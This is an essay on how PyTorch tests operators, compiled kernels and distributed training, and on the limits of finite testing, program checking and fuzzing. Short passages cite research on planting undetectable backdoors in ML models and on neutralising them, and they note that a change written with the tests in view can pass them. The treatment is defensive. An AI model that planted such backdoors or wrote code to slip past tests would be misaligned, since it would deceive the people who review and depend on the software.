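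Testing every combination of operators would be impractical. A registry of 300 operators has 90,000 ordered pairs and 27 million ordered chains of three, before counting shapes, dtypes and memory layouts. Many of these combinations can't fuse, and Inductor applies general rules, so one test of a rule can cover many programs. But even a large number of tests can miss a rule that fails only for an unusual combination.

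PyTorch also has hand-written tests for compiled code. In Debian's copy of the source, test_torchinductor.py is about 430 kilobytes, more than nine times the size of the file with the OpInfo template. Another file tests the code that finds and replaces patterns of operators. File size is a poor measure of coverage, but these tests can include operator sequences that the registry never produces.

Comparing a whole compiled model with its eager version tests the fused kernels that the model uses. Choosing a tolerance is difficult because small rounding differences can grow from layer to layer. When one image model failed at random, PyTorch's *[inductor] Use a large tolerance for botnet26t_256* raised the model's tolerance before anyone had found the cause. Comparing the outputs of each layer would have shown where the difference began and allowed tighter tolerances in earlier layers.

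PyTorch can also run its regular tests with TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that captures Python code, when PYTORCH_TEST_WITH_DYNAMO is set. This covers many more programs than the operator registry. But Inductor generates the kernels in a separate step, so a pass with this setting isn't necessarily evidence that those kernels are correct.

### The missing reference operators

The contributor who found that some test groups left out the Python references later reported the results of adding them. According to *Addressing Test hole for PrimTorch decomposition operators*, most of the failures in the first batch came from the test definitions, because the references had inherited some settings from the ordinary operators but not the instructions to skip certain tests. One failure seemed to be a real bug, in which the references for Fourier transforms behaved inconsistently when given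 an empty tensor.

A previously untested group produced only one apparent bug in that batch, which is reassuring about the references. How PyTorch maintains the groups is more of a concern. A developer who welcomed the fixes added that "there isn't really anyone captaining the ship here," and the omission had not caused any test to fail. An automatic list of the operators that each template leaves out would make such gaps easier to find.

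### How several processes share a calculation

PyTorch programs that use several GPUs normally start one process for each, and each process has a number called its rank. The processes exchange data through collectives, operations in which they all take part. Suppose that four workers hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Collective | Result |
|---|---|
| All-reduce, with addition | Every worker gets the sum, 10 |
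| All-gather | Every worker gets the full list, (1, 2, 3, 4) |

A related collective, reduce-scatter, adds up the workers' tensors and gives each worker a different piece of the total.

The simplest way to distribute training is to give every worker a full copy of the network and a different part of the data. The workers then average their gradients with an all-reduce. Fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) training saves memory by storing only a piece of the parameters on each worker. Before a layer runs, an all-gather assembles its parameters. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter combines the gradients and gives each worker the piece it needs to update its own parameters.

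PyTorch's distributed tensor, or DTensor, applies the same idea to individual tensors. A program can use a DTensor like an ordinary tensor while each worker stores only a part, called a shard. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.tensor* (2025), DTensor handles the storage, the calculation and the collectives. The documentation still described DTensor as alpha in April 2026.

DTensor needs rules for how each operator treats shards. To multiply the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by a column of four ones, each of four workers can multiply one pair of numbers. Their results are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which DTensor has to record as parts of a sum. If a rule wrongly marked them as finished results, the program could return 1 instead of 10, even though every worker multiplied correctly.

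### Testing DTensor with the operator registry

PyTorch's *test_dtensor_ops.py* reuses op_db to look for mistakes of this kind. In PyTorch 2.6.0, the test works as follows:

1. Run the operator normally on each sample input.
2. Convert the inputs to DTensors shared among four workers, trying each combination of sharding choices.
3. Run the operator on the DTensors and gather the full result.
4. Compare its shape and values with the ordinary result.

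This comparison is well suited to finding errors in the sharding rules, because the ordinary calculation doesn't use them. It can't find an error in a local kernel that both calculations run. The test uses only float32 and runs only on the CPU. According to a comment, the developers have to investigate an illegal memory access on Nvidia GPUs before they can turn the GPU tests back on.

The file also changes the registry's standard dimensions to 2, 4, 12 and 24, so that tensors divide more evenly. This can hide mistakes in averages. For example, the mean of the numbers 1 to 7 is 4, but splitting them into groups of 2, 2, 2 and 1 and averaging the groups' means (1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7) gives 4.375. With groups of equal size, this faulty method would give the right answer, apart from rounding.

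Many operators don't pass the test. When PyTorch's developers turned it on, PyTorch's *[dtensor] enable op db tests by using multithreaded test case* reported 175 passes (28 per cent), 42 skips and 397 expected failures. PyTorch 2.6.0 still lists about 370 expected failures, including dropout, convolution and nn.functional.linear, which computes a standard network layer.

An expected failure may only mean that DTensor has no rule for one way of sharding the operator's inputs and raises an error, which is much safer for users than a wrong result. But each test covers every sharding combination, so one unsupported combination can put the whole operator on the list of expected failures and hide wrong results in the others.

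The file skips matmul, apparently because the new dimensions produce invalid inputs for it and several other operators, but it still tests the simpler mm. PyTorch also has a file of hand-written DTensor tests for matrix operations, *test_matrix_ops.py*. In PyTorch 2.9.1, that file includes checks for GPUs that support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so some of its tests probably need recent hardware.

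### A backward pass that doesn't seem to run

The DTensor template is also supposed to run a backward pass, but it never does so when the operator returns a single result. After calling the operator, the template converts the distributed result to an ordinary tensor to compare the values. It then starts the backward pass only if the result is a DTensor, and by that point a single result has already been converted.

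If the operator returns a tuple of tensors, the code calls a DTensor function on the first one, which raises an error because an ordinary tensor doesn't have that function. The template catches errors from this step and prints a message instead of failing, with a note to remove the guard "after gaining more confidence".

The template's steps appear to be in the wrong order. Even in the right order, they would only check that the backward pass ran, because the template never compares the gradients with those of the ordinary calculation. A stronger test would run both backward passes with the same incoming gradient, gather the distributed gradients, compare them with the ordinary ones, and fail on any error. Hand-written tests may do this for particular operators, but they don't cover every operator in the registry.

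### Real and simulated communication

The four workers in the DTensor test are threads in one process, and they exchange data through simulated collectives. The developers ran the full set of tests this way in about 80 seconds on an Amazon cloud machine. With separate processes, the tests took from 40 minutes to more than an hour.

That is a large saving, and simulated communication can expose many errors in sharding rules. For example, a program that adds results it should have concatenated will give the wrong answer even when threads simulate the communication. But simulation can't expose errors in the real communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, or catch a GPU kernel that sometimes reads a result before the transfer has finished.

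The threaded DTensor tests sometimes hung for unknown reasons, so PyTorch's *Skip dtensor ops on CPU-only runner due to flaky timeout* turned them off on test machines without an Nvidia GPU. They kept running on machines with one, where they weren't flaky.

PyTorch 2.10 offers another kind of simulation, called LocalTensor. One process holds every worker's shard, applies each operator to the shards separately and imitates the collectives without a network. According to the release notes, developers can use it to test DTensor with uneven shards. Such a test could expose the faulty average described above. LocalTensor is meant only for debugging, because it is too slow for production training.

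Other distributed tests use real communication libraries. A 2024 version of PyTorch's test runner has separate settings for NCCL and for MPI, an older standard for passing messages between processes. It runs the MPI tests with three processes. Tests with real libraries can find errors that simulation misses, but they take longer, and the NCCL tests need GPUs.

### Four workers and the wrong divisor

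FSDP coordinates many operators over a whole training step, so it has no OpInfo entry. Developers have to write tests for it and other distributed training methods by hand. These tests should compare the result with training on one device, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w = 10, and its loss for a target x is ½(w − x)². The derivative with respect to w is w − x. Four workers, two on each of two machines, have one target each:

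| Worker | Machine | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 8 |

An all-reduce gives every worker the sum, 20. The program should divide this by the total number of workers, 4, to get an average gradient of 5. Instead, it divides by the number of workers on each machine, 2, and gets 10.

Every part passes its own test. Subtraction and squaring return the right values, gradcheck confirms each worker's gradient, the all-reduce adds correctly, and dividing 20 by 2 gives 10. The mistake is the choice of divisor, which none of these tests checks.

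Training one copy of the model on all four targets exposes it. With the loss averaged over the targets, the gradient is 5. If each training step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, w becomes 9.5 in the single-device model and 9 in the distributed one, a difference larger than any reasonable tolerance.

Without such a comparison, the error could be hard to see. Doubling the gradient in this kind of training has the same effect as doubling the step size, so the loss may still fall normally. All four workers also agree with one another, so checking whether their parameters match wouldn't reveal the error.

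If all four workers were on one machine, the number per machine would also be 4 and the faulty program would pass, so a test has to use two machines or imitate them. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter updates, can also hide the error. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a constant factor of two almost cancels. A test should therefore compare the gradients before the optimizer uses them.

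The reference needs to be independent too. If a test compared FSDP with another distributed method on the same four workers, and both used the wrong divisor, the results would match. Training on one device doesn't need to divide by the number of workers, so it can't have this error.

### Compiling a distributed program

In a distributed job that uses torch.compile, each worker compiles its program independently, but all workers must compile and recompile in exactly the same way, according to a 2026 keynote from PyTorch. A test that gives every worker data of the same shape may never show what happens if only one of them has to recompile.

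The supported combinations also change between releases. FSDP2, the newer version of FSDP, adds steps around each layer. According to the release notes for PyTorch 2.12.0, the compiler can no longer include these steps in one uninterrupted program, so users have to allow graph breaks there or compile the model before applying FSDP2. These options divide the program differently and may produce different fused kernels, so testing one doesn't fully test the other.

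### Which hardware runs the tests, and when

In about 2022, *ci: Move multigpu to periodic* (Uriegas) moved PyTorch's multi-GPU job to the periodic workflow because the project could start only a limited number of the machines it needed, and developers' wait for the job's results had doubled within a week. Uriegas moved the distributed tests for AMD GPUs for similar reasons.

By May 2024, tests on single GPUs from manufacturers other than Nvidia ran sooner than that. For one optimizer change, PyTorch's *[optim] Fix: wrong ASGD implementation* shows the trunk workflow running tests on Apple, AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

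Developers differ widely in how often they use each of the labels that start a workflow early on a pull request. Figures from June 2026 on Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data about open-source projects, give these totals for PyTorch's pull requests:

| Label | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| ciflow/trunk | 22,038 |
| ciflow/inductor | 16,723 |
| ciflow/rocm, for AMD GPUs | 1,106 |
| ciflow/periodic | 945 |

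The trunk and Inductor jobs therefore often run before a merge. The trunk label is about 23 times as common as the periodic one. It is unclear whether the main multi-GPU job is still in the periodic workflow. If it is, most changes reach main without running it, and a distributed error could also reach viable/strict.

PyTorch's CI has newer Nvidia hardware. In July 2025, a notice on its status page warned of longer queues for H100 GPUs because one machine, apparently with eight of them, was down. If losing one machine can lengthen the queue, running every multi-GPU test on every pull request would probably be impractical. The notice doesn't identify the jobs that use these machines.

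In 2025, PyTorch's *Enable sample nightly PT2 benchmark on B200* added a nightly torch.compile benchmark on the newer B200. The benchmark does not run on each pull request, and a nightly run can include many commits, so developers may have to test several of them to find the one that caused a change.

Companies that make other accelerators can now test pull requests on their own machines. In 2026, PyTorch described a relay that notifies approved outside projects when a pull request changes and collects their test results. This could expose hardware-specific errors before a merge without adding to the load on PyTorch's own GPUs, but coverage depends on which tests each company chooses to run.

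## What passing a finite set of tests can establish

Suppose an operator returns a wrong result for one input in 10,000, and a developer tests it on 1,000 random inputs. Each test has a 99.99 per cent chance of missing the fault, and the chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In general, if a fault affects a fraction p of the inputs that the tests draw from, n independent tests all miss it with probability

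(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/10,000, the formula gives:

| Tests | Chance that every test passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

A developer normally knows n but not p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If a complication hasn't occurred in 300 operations, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

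Eypasch and colleagues gave the rule for n above 30. The exact limit isn't hard to compute, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022). For the 20 sample inputs of torch.sum, it is about 14 per cent. Even if those inputs were random draws, a fault affecting one input in ten would have a 12 per cent chance of being missed by all of them.

The limit has 95 per cent confidence, which means that if p were above the limit, n passes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that p is below the limit need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely a fault was before the tests ran. A fault is more likely after a large rewrite of a kernel than after a correction to a comment.

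A developer chooses the shapes and options of PyTorch's sample inputs, and usually only the numbers inside the tensors are random, so the inputs aren't really random draws. This is much better than random sampling for testing the branches that the developer thought of. For example, a fault in summing over the last dimension will show up every time. But even a million more samples of the same shapes would not test a branch that needs a larger tensor. Repeated runs that start from the same random seed don't increase the sample size n, because they repeat the same numbers.

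### The Pentium's division table

A fault can be much more common in use than in the tests. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly, because five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) put the error rate at one in nine billion random double-precision divisions. By the rule of three, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. At Pratt's figure of 75 minutes per nine billion divisions, that would have taken nearly four hours.

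Pratt then tried whole numbers below 100 with one millionth subtracted from each, such as 4.999999. On the same chip, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million, an error rate more than 20 million times as high as before. With these inputs, 1,200 tests would have been enough.

Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. Any such estimate depends on which numbers people divide, and rounding routinely produces near-integers like Pratt's.

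Pratt also pointed out that a tester choosing inputs by hand who believed the missing entries were unreachable would have had no reason to target them, even while trying to exercise every reachable part of the chip. Random inputs don't depend on that belief. Similarly, someone writing an OpInfo entry has no reason to test a combination of arguments they are sure can't happen.

### Tests that the author has read

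The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the fault doesn't depend on the test inputs, but someone who has read the tests can choose a change for which p is zero. That change will pass whether there are ten tests or a thousand, so the rule of three doesn't limit its failure rate on inputs outside the tests.

The formula applies again if someone else draws new inputs after the change is final, but only to the distribution those inputs come from, and a rare enough fault will still pass the tests.

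*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit on testing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody without the key can feasibly find by querying the model.

This doesn't transfer directly to PyTorch, because reviewers can read the source code as well as run it. A matrix multiplication has a known purpose, and code that treats a few special inputs differently needs a justification. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also have results for inspectors who have a complete description of the model, but a trained model consists mostly of numbers that no reader can check against an intended meaning. The advantage of source code disappears if nobody reads the code carefully. It is smaller for cuBLAS, which Nvidia distributes without source code, and for an installed package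 that doesn't match the published source.

### Formats small enough to test completely

Some operators have so few possible input values that a test can check all of them. A float16 or bfloat16 number has 16 bits, so an elementwise function of one such number has only 65,536 possible inputs, which fit in a single 256 × 256 tensor.

A function of two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, the same number as a function of one float32 number. A GPU can test that many in batches, although computing accurate reference results may take much longer. Testing every input to a function of one float64 number would take about 585 years at a billion inputs per second.

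Passing a test on every possible input value covers only the code and hardware that the test ran on. A kernel may process most of a tensor several numbers at a time and the rest one by one, so the test has to send every value through both pieces of code. It also has to run on each kind of hardware. Testing every input is infeasible for matrix multiplication, because two 10 × 10 float16 matrices can hold more than 10^960 combinations of values.

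### Where a change can fall outside the tests

Most operators have to be tested on a sample of their inputs, and passing those tests supports a general claim only under some assumptions. The changes that PyTorch's tests are likely to miss can be classified by which assumption fails.

| What the error depends on | Assumption that fails | Closest existing test | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
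| Input values | Test values resemble the values in use | Elementwise tests with large and extreme values | New random values, and tensors saved from real training runs |
| Shape or memory layout | Small tensors run the same code as large ones | test_noncontiguous_samples, and the larger elementwise reference inputs | Large random shapes, with the same calculation split into small pieces |
| dtype | A correct float64 kernel implies correct kernels in other formats | Elementwise tests, and the compiled-gradient comparison on GPUs | Outputs and gradients in every format against float64 |
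| Hardware | One device stands for the others | test_compare_cpu | The same inputs on every supported generation of GPU |
| The function itself, with a matching derivative | The forward and backward code are independently right | Comparison with NumPy | An independently written function, plus finite differences of that function |
| Nothing in particular, but the error is smaller than the tolerance | Small differences are rounding errors | Ordinary comparisons, entry by entry | Average signed error, or bitwise comparison with an earlier release |
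| Many calls, as in random number generation | One call is enough to show a fault | Hand-written tests of random distributions | Exact comparison of the generator's sequence, and long statistical tests |
| Compilation or several processes | Eager, single-process results carry over | test_comprehensive and the DTensor operator tests | Whole models against eager mode and against one device |

A developer can check large shapes against the small ones that the tests already cover. The sum of a million numbers should equal the total of 1,000 sums of 1,000 numbers each, apart from rounding. If the large sum uses code that the small ones never reach, a fault in that code will make the two totals differ. Matrix products can be split into blocks and checked in the same way. For layout, test_noncontiguous_samples is a good start, but PyTorch skips it on Windows, with a note that developers must first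 fix the operators that fail there.

The test `test_multiple_devices` runs every operator on each GPU in a machine that has at least two. It uses only the first sample input and checks only that the result is stored on the right GPU, so a wrong number would pass. Comparing the numbers too would be easy, but it would reveal little about hardware differences because the GPUs in one machine are usually identical. Comparing saved outputs from CI machines with different GPUs would be more useful.

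Detecting an error below the tolerance requires a different statistic, such as the average error, rather than more tests. Rounding typically moves a bfloat16 result between 1 and 2 by about 0.002, so a steady error of 0.001 can't be distinguished from rounding in any one result. Averaged over 10,000 results spread across that range, the rounding errors mostly cancel to about 0.00002, and the steady error is about 50 times that. Some hardware has a legitimate bias, as with TF32 on AMD's MI300, so the developer should compare the average error with its value before the change rather than with zero.

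Testing random number generation takes even larger samples. A function that should return 0 or 1 with equal probability might return 1 with probability 0.501. In 1,000 calls, it would return 501 ones on average instead of 500, but chance typically moves the count by about 16. In ten million calls, the average excess would be 10,000, and chance would typically move the count by only about 1,600. Halving the bias quadruples the number of calls needed to detect it. Counting ones also misses patterns, since a function that alternated between 0 and 1 would return the right number of each.

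Comparing a software random number generator with an independent version of the same algorithm takes less work than running statistical tests. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the two versions should produce exactly the same integers, and one mismatch is enough to show a fault. Statistical tests are still useful for the later step that turns those integers into, say, normally distributed numbers.

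A fault may appear only under a combination of conditions, such as large matrices in bfloat16 on one generation of GPU. Testing every combination of ten shapes, four dtypes, five kinds of GPU and three ways of running (eager, compiled and distributed) would take 600 runs per operator. As few as 50 runs can include every pair of settings. Those runs would expose any fault that appears whenever two particular settings occur together, but they could miss one that needs three.

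### Checking results during use

Developers who test a program before release always have to guess which inputs users will have. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes an alternative called program checking, in which a second, simpler program checks each answer as the first one produces it. The checker should reject a wrong answer with high probability, and it should accept the answer if the program is right on every input. Checking an answer doesn't show whether the program is right on untried inputs, but a user who only needs the present answer may not care.

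To check a sorted list, for example, the checker confirms that the numbers are in order and are the same numbers as in the input. PyTorch's sort also returns each number's original position, which makes the second check easy. The checker needs no tolerance because sorting doesn't round anything.

Freivalds' check does the same for matrix products. For two 4096 × 4096 matrices, it needs about 1,400 times less arithmetic than the product. The time saving is smaller on a GPU, because most of the time in a matrix-vector product goes to reading the matrix from memory. For an operator such as addition, any check takes about as long as the original calculation.

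A checker also needs random numbers that the kernel's author couldn't predict. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum suggested generating and preprocessing them in advance so that checkers can keep up with real-time systems. This would suit a trained network, where B in the product AB could be a layer's fixed weights. A checker could calculate Br once for a random vector r and reuse it for every new A.

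The same idea works for communication between processes. Before an all-reduce, each worker computes a weighted sum of its tensor's elements, using the same random weights as every other worker. These sums should add up to the same weighted sum of the all-reduce's output. This check would expose data that the communication library corrupted or left out, but not a wrong divisor later in the program. It requires exchanging one more number per worker.

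In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (1996), Blum and Wasserman proposed building checkers into hardware and software to guard against errors like the Pentium's. For division, a checker can multiply the quotient by the divisor and compare the result with the dividend. This check would have easily caught the Pentium's largest errors, which were about one part in 16,000.

### The trouble with rounding

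Most of this theory assumes exact arithmetic, such as arithmetic on whole numbers. *Trustworthy Computations*, a thesis that includes a package of checkers for linear algebra, explains that approximate calculations are much harder to check.

The matrix example shows why. Suppose the entries of a 4096 × 4096 bfloat16 product lie between 1 and 2, and the checker adds up each row with random plus and minus signs. Each entry has a rounding error of about 0.002. Over a row of 4096 entries, these typically add up to about 0.14, so the checker needs a threshold of perhaps 0.7 to avoid false alarms. One entry could be wrong by 0.5 and pass. An ordinary comparison with a reference would reject that entry, because it allows an error of at most about 0.03.

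A threshold that allows for the worst case, with every rounding error in the same direction, has to be 4096 times the error of one entry. Rounding errors typically add up to only 64 (the square root of 4096) times that error, so a threshold based on typical errors can be 64 times tighter. The tighter threshold would occasionally cause a false alarm, which the program could resolve by repeating the check with a new random vector or recalculating the product in higher precision.

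### Self-testing and self-correcting programs

A related idea is to use the program to test itself. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) developed this idea for functions that satisfy a simple rule. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it with remainders. The remainder of a sum equals the remainder of the sum of the remainders. When divided by 10, 18 and 29 leave 8 and 9, which add up to 17, and 17 leaves 7. The sum of 18 and 29 is 47, which also leaves 7.

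The self-tester has two parts:

- **The linear test** draws two random numbers and checks that the program's answers follow this rule.
- **The neighbour test** draws one random number and checks that adding 1 to it adds 1 to the remainder.

A program that always returned 0 would pass the linear test, and so would one that doubled every remainder, because each program's outputs are consistent with one another. The neighbour test catches both programs because it checks their outputs against one fact from outside the program.

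A pass in both parts shows, with high probability, that the program is right on most random inputs. A self-corrector handles the inputs where it fails. To find the remainder of x, the self-corrector chooses a random x₁, sets x₂ = x − x₁, runs the program on both and adds the answers. The numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so x₁ and x₂ are each completely random. If the program is wrong on one input in five, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most two in five, so the sum is right at least three times in five. After enough repeats with new values of x₁, the most common sum is almost certainly correct.

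With Warmbrand's settings for modular multiplication and a 1 per cent chance of a wrong verdict, the self-tester calls the program about 21,000 times. It fails programs with an error rate of 1/16 or more, passes those with a rate of 1/864 or less, and can pass or fail those in between. The self-corrector then needs about 220 calls for each answer.

With a self-corrector, the tests only have to show that the program is wrong on fewer than one input in 16, which takes a manageable number of random tests. Showing that it is wrong on fewer than one in a billion would take billions. The self-corrector compensates for the remaining errors, even on an input that someone chose maliciously, because it gives the program only random pieces of that input.

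*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models with planted backdoors and shows that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. It also explains why querying the model at points near the suspicious input isn't enough. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's outputs on all nearby inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy, so the queries have to come from the whole distribution of ordinary inputs.

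Matrix multiplication is a natural candidate for the same treatment, since AB = (A − R)B + RB for any matrix R. For example, if A = 7, B = 6 and R = 3, then 7 × 6 = 4 × 6 + 3 × 6. If a kernel were wrong only for particular values in A, a random R would probably produce an A − R and R without those values, and the two sides would differ.

But the guarantee is weaker for real numbers than for whole numbers. No distribution spreads evenly over all real numbers, so A − R still contains some information about A. Goldwasser and colleagues had to construct correlated random inputs to get around this, and their methods for real-valued data apply where the true function is close to linear or polynomial. The extra product also adds its own rounding error. Doubling or tripling the computation for every matrix product would be unacceptable for most PyTorch users, but a developer could run the comparison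 on a small random share of calls, or only in tests.

### Private inputs, references and earlier releases

PyTorch's maintainers would probably get the most protection for the least work by drawing new test inputs after a change is final. They could keep the same tests and keep the random seed secret until the run has finished. The OpInfo functions that generate inputs would also need to cover a wider range of shapes, because a new seed changes only the input values.

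Using a new random seed on every CI run would make more tests flaky, because random inputs sometimes land near a corner, such as the end of clamp's range, and make a correct operator fail. CI would have to record the seed so that developers could repeat a failure. New seeds would make sense in a nightly run or before a release, with fixed ones kept for pull requests. The seed is also harder to keep secret from an insider than from an outsider, since someone who can change the CI machines may be able to read or choose it.

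An independent reference protects against a different problem, a wrong idea of what the operator should return. Warmbrand warns that a mistake common enough to occur in one program is likely to occur in another. The reference should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen the operator's code, work from the mathematical definition and use float64 or better. It doesn't need to be fast. Writing and maintaining one seems worth the effort for operators that many models use, such as softmax, normalization and matrix multiplication. For several hundred others, checking a few known properties would probably be a better use of time.

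PyTorch's general output tests don't compare an operator with its version in an earlier release. If a change is only supposed to reorganise the code, the old and new versions should return identical bits on the same machine with the same inputs, libraries and settings. Comparing them needs no tolerance, so it is the best check for small errors. It works equally well for bfloat16 and for gradients, and nobody has to write a reference implementation.

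Explaining the differences would take more work than computing them, because a new compiler or a new version of cuBLAS can change the rounding in many operators at once. Running 300 operators in five dtypes on four kinds of GPU, with 1,000 inputs each, would take six million calls. At a millisecond per call, each version would need 100 minutes in total, or 25 minutes on each kind of GPU. For GPU kernels whose results vary from run to run, developers would have to use a deterministic mode or compare averages over many runs.

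When a change alters the rounding on purpose, a developer can still compare the results with those of an earlier release to measure how far they moved and whether they moved in one direction. If developers compare each version only with the one before it, a series of small shifts could each look acceptable but add up to a large one, so it would be better to also compare against a fixed, older baseline. An error already in the baseline will appear in both sets of results, so only an independent reference can reveal it.

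## Experiments that searched for bugs the tests had missed

A fuzzer is a program that runs other software on large numbers of generated inputs to look for errors. Researchers have run fuzzers on released versions of PyTorch, which had already been through PyTorch's own tests. If a fuzzer finds a previously unknown numerical bug in one of these versions, the tests either left out the call that triggers it or checked that call too loosely.

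### How ∇Fuzz checks a gradient

In *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (2023), Yang, Tu and colleagues presented ∇Fuzz, which they describe as the first fuzzer for automatic differentiation. They ran it on PyTorch 1.11, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow.

A fuzzer needs valid calls to start from, but Python functions rarely declare which shapes and types they accept. ∇Fuzz gets its calls from an older fuzzer, FreeFuzz, which runs documentation examples, developers' tests and published models and records the arguments of every library call. ∇Fuzz then randomly alters those arguments, including both tensors and options such as the dimension to sum over, 1,000 times for each function. This covered 1,071 of 1,592 PyTorch functions.

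For each call, ∇Fuzz does the following:

1. Run the function ten times. If the results differ, treat the function as random and stop.
2. Run it again with backward mode and with forward mode, and compare both outputs with the direct result.
3. Compare the gradients from backward mode, forward mode and finite differences.
4. If everything agrees, treat the gradient calculation as a new function and repeat the steps, which tests second derivatives.

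∇Fuzz uses gradcheck for finite differences in PyTorch. Much of its contribution is therefore to run an existing PyTorch check on a wider set of arguments. Like gradcheck, it can't detect an error that the output and the gradient share.

∇Fuzz skips random functions, but it can still find bugs in them on inputs where their output isn't random. For example, rrelu leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a random slope. With two positive inputs, its output isn't random, so ∇Fuzz checked the gradient. Autograd returned 0 where finite differences gave 1. PyTorch's developers called it a massive bug and fixed it immediately.

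### Filtering out false alarms

Without any filtering, 62 per cent of the gradient mismatches in PyTorch were false alarms. Two filters reduced this to 21 per cent.

One of ∇Fuzz's filters removes cases at corners, such as the absolute value function at 0, where autograd may use a convention that finite differences don't reproduce. It picks five random points within 0.0001 of the input and drops the case if the output or the finite-difference gradient at any of them differs from its value at the input.

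The other filter drops calls whose inputs and outputs have different precision. Suppose a program sums a float64 tensor containing only the number 16 and returns the result in float16. Float16 numbers just above 16 are about 0.016 apart, so changing the input by 0.0001 doesn't change the output. The finite difference is 0, although the correct gradient is 1.

Yang and colleagues checked the mismatches by hand and found that the filters had removed no real bugs. When they increased the distance in the corner filter to 0.001, it removed two real bugs.

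The corner filter could also drop a real fault that affects only one input value, because the correct results around that value would make the fault look like a corner. Few accidental bugs are that narrow, but a deliberate change could be. Someone searching for deliberate changes should therefore keep the dropped cases and compare their outputs with an independent reference.

### PyTorch's share of the bugs

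| | All four libraries | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 173 | 80 |
| Confirmed by developers | 144 | 77 |
| Confirmed and previously unknown | 117 | 62 |
| Confirmed and in automatic differentiation | 107 | 64 |
| Rejected by developers | 6 | 3 |
| Awaiting a decision | 23 | 0 |

Of the 64 bugs ∇Fuzz found in PyTorch's automatic differentiation, 33 affected only backward mode, 9 only forward mode and 22 both. If both modes return the same wrong gradient, only a comparison with finite differences can expose the error. ∇Fuzz also found two more confirmed bugs in PyTorch's finite-difference code, which is used to check gradients.

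The totals include crashes as well as wrong numbers. For instance, one loss function crashed during the backward pass when its two inputs had a particular combination of shapes. But many of the bugs were serious. In May and June 2022, when the researchers were reporting their results, PyTorch's developers labeled 11 automatic differentiation bugs high-priority, and ∇Fuzz had found six of them.

∇Fuzz ran on PyTorch for about 26 hours and reached 25.8 per cent of the lines in PyTorch's C++ code. The version tested had at least 62 previously unknown bugs, and a longer run or a different fuzzer could find more.

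### The trace of a tall matrix

One of the PyTorch bugs was in torch.trace, which adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A matrix with four rows and two columns has two diagonal entries, so the gradient of its trace should contain two 1s and six 0s. Forward mode returned this gradient, but backward mode returned one with three 1s. The developers confirmed the bug, and Yang and colleagues attributed it to a wrong formula in backward mode.

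The extra 1 suggests that the formula kept moving forward three places in memory until it reached the end of the matrix. PyTorch normally stores a matrix row by row, so the eight entries are at positions 0 to 7 and the two diagonal entries are at positions 0 and 3. Another step of three would also mark position 6, which is in the fourth row.

If this was the cause, the error would appear only in matrices with at least two more rows than columns. A test on a square or wide matrix would miss it. So would a test on a 3 × 2 matrix, which has positions 0 to 5, because the formula would stop after the two correct entries.

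Gradcheck would have caught the mistake if it had been run on a 4 × 2 matrix. The finite difference for the wrong entry is 0 and autograd's value is 1, but slow mode allows an error of only 0.00001. Fast mode would almost certainly have caught it too, because eight entries are too few to dilute an error that large. Tighter tolerances wouldn't have helped with smaller matrices, because the error didn't occur with them.

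The trace operator had no tests before an earlier PyTorch code change, *Add test for trace (#47125)*. The new tests exposed a difference between the operator's CPU and CUDA results. The gradient bug remained after they were added, so PyTorch's gradient tests had probably never used a matrix tall enough to trigger it.

Another confirmed bug appeared only when the input and the threshold of the hardshrink operator were both exactly 0. Hardshrink leaves a number unchanged if its size is above the threshold and otherwise returns 0. With a threshold of 0, it returns every number unchanged, so its gradient should be 1 everywhere, but both autograd modes returned a gradient of 0 at x = 0. A million random inputs would probably have missed this bug, because a random number is almost never exactly 0. A single test with both arguments set to 0 would have found it.

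### Fuzzers in 2025 and 2026

Several later fuzzers compare compiled programs with eager mode, and some use language models to write the programs. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes one such fuzzer, guided by feedback, that found 98 bugs in PyTorch, of which developers confirmed 87 and fixed 53. In one of these bugs, Inductor fused a padding operator with two operators that rearrange a tensor. Its code treated a value as always positive when it could also be zero, so the program returned wrong results. This bug is in the public CVE list of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-46148.

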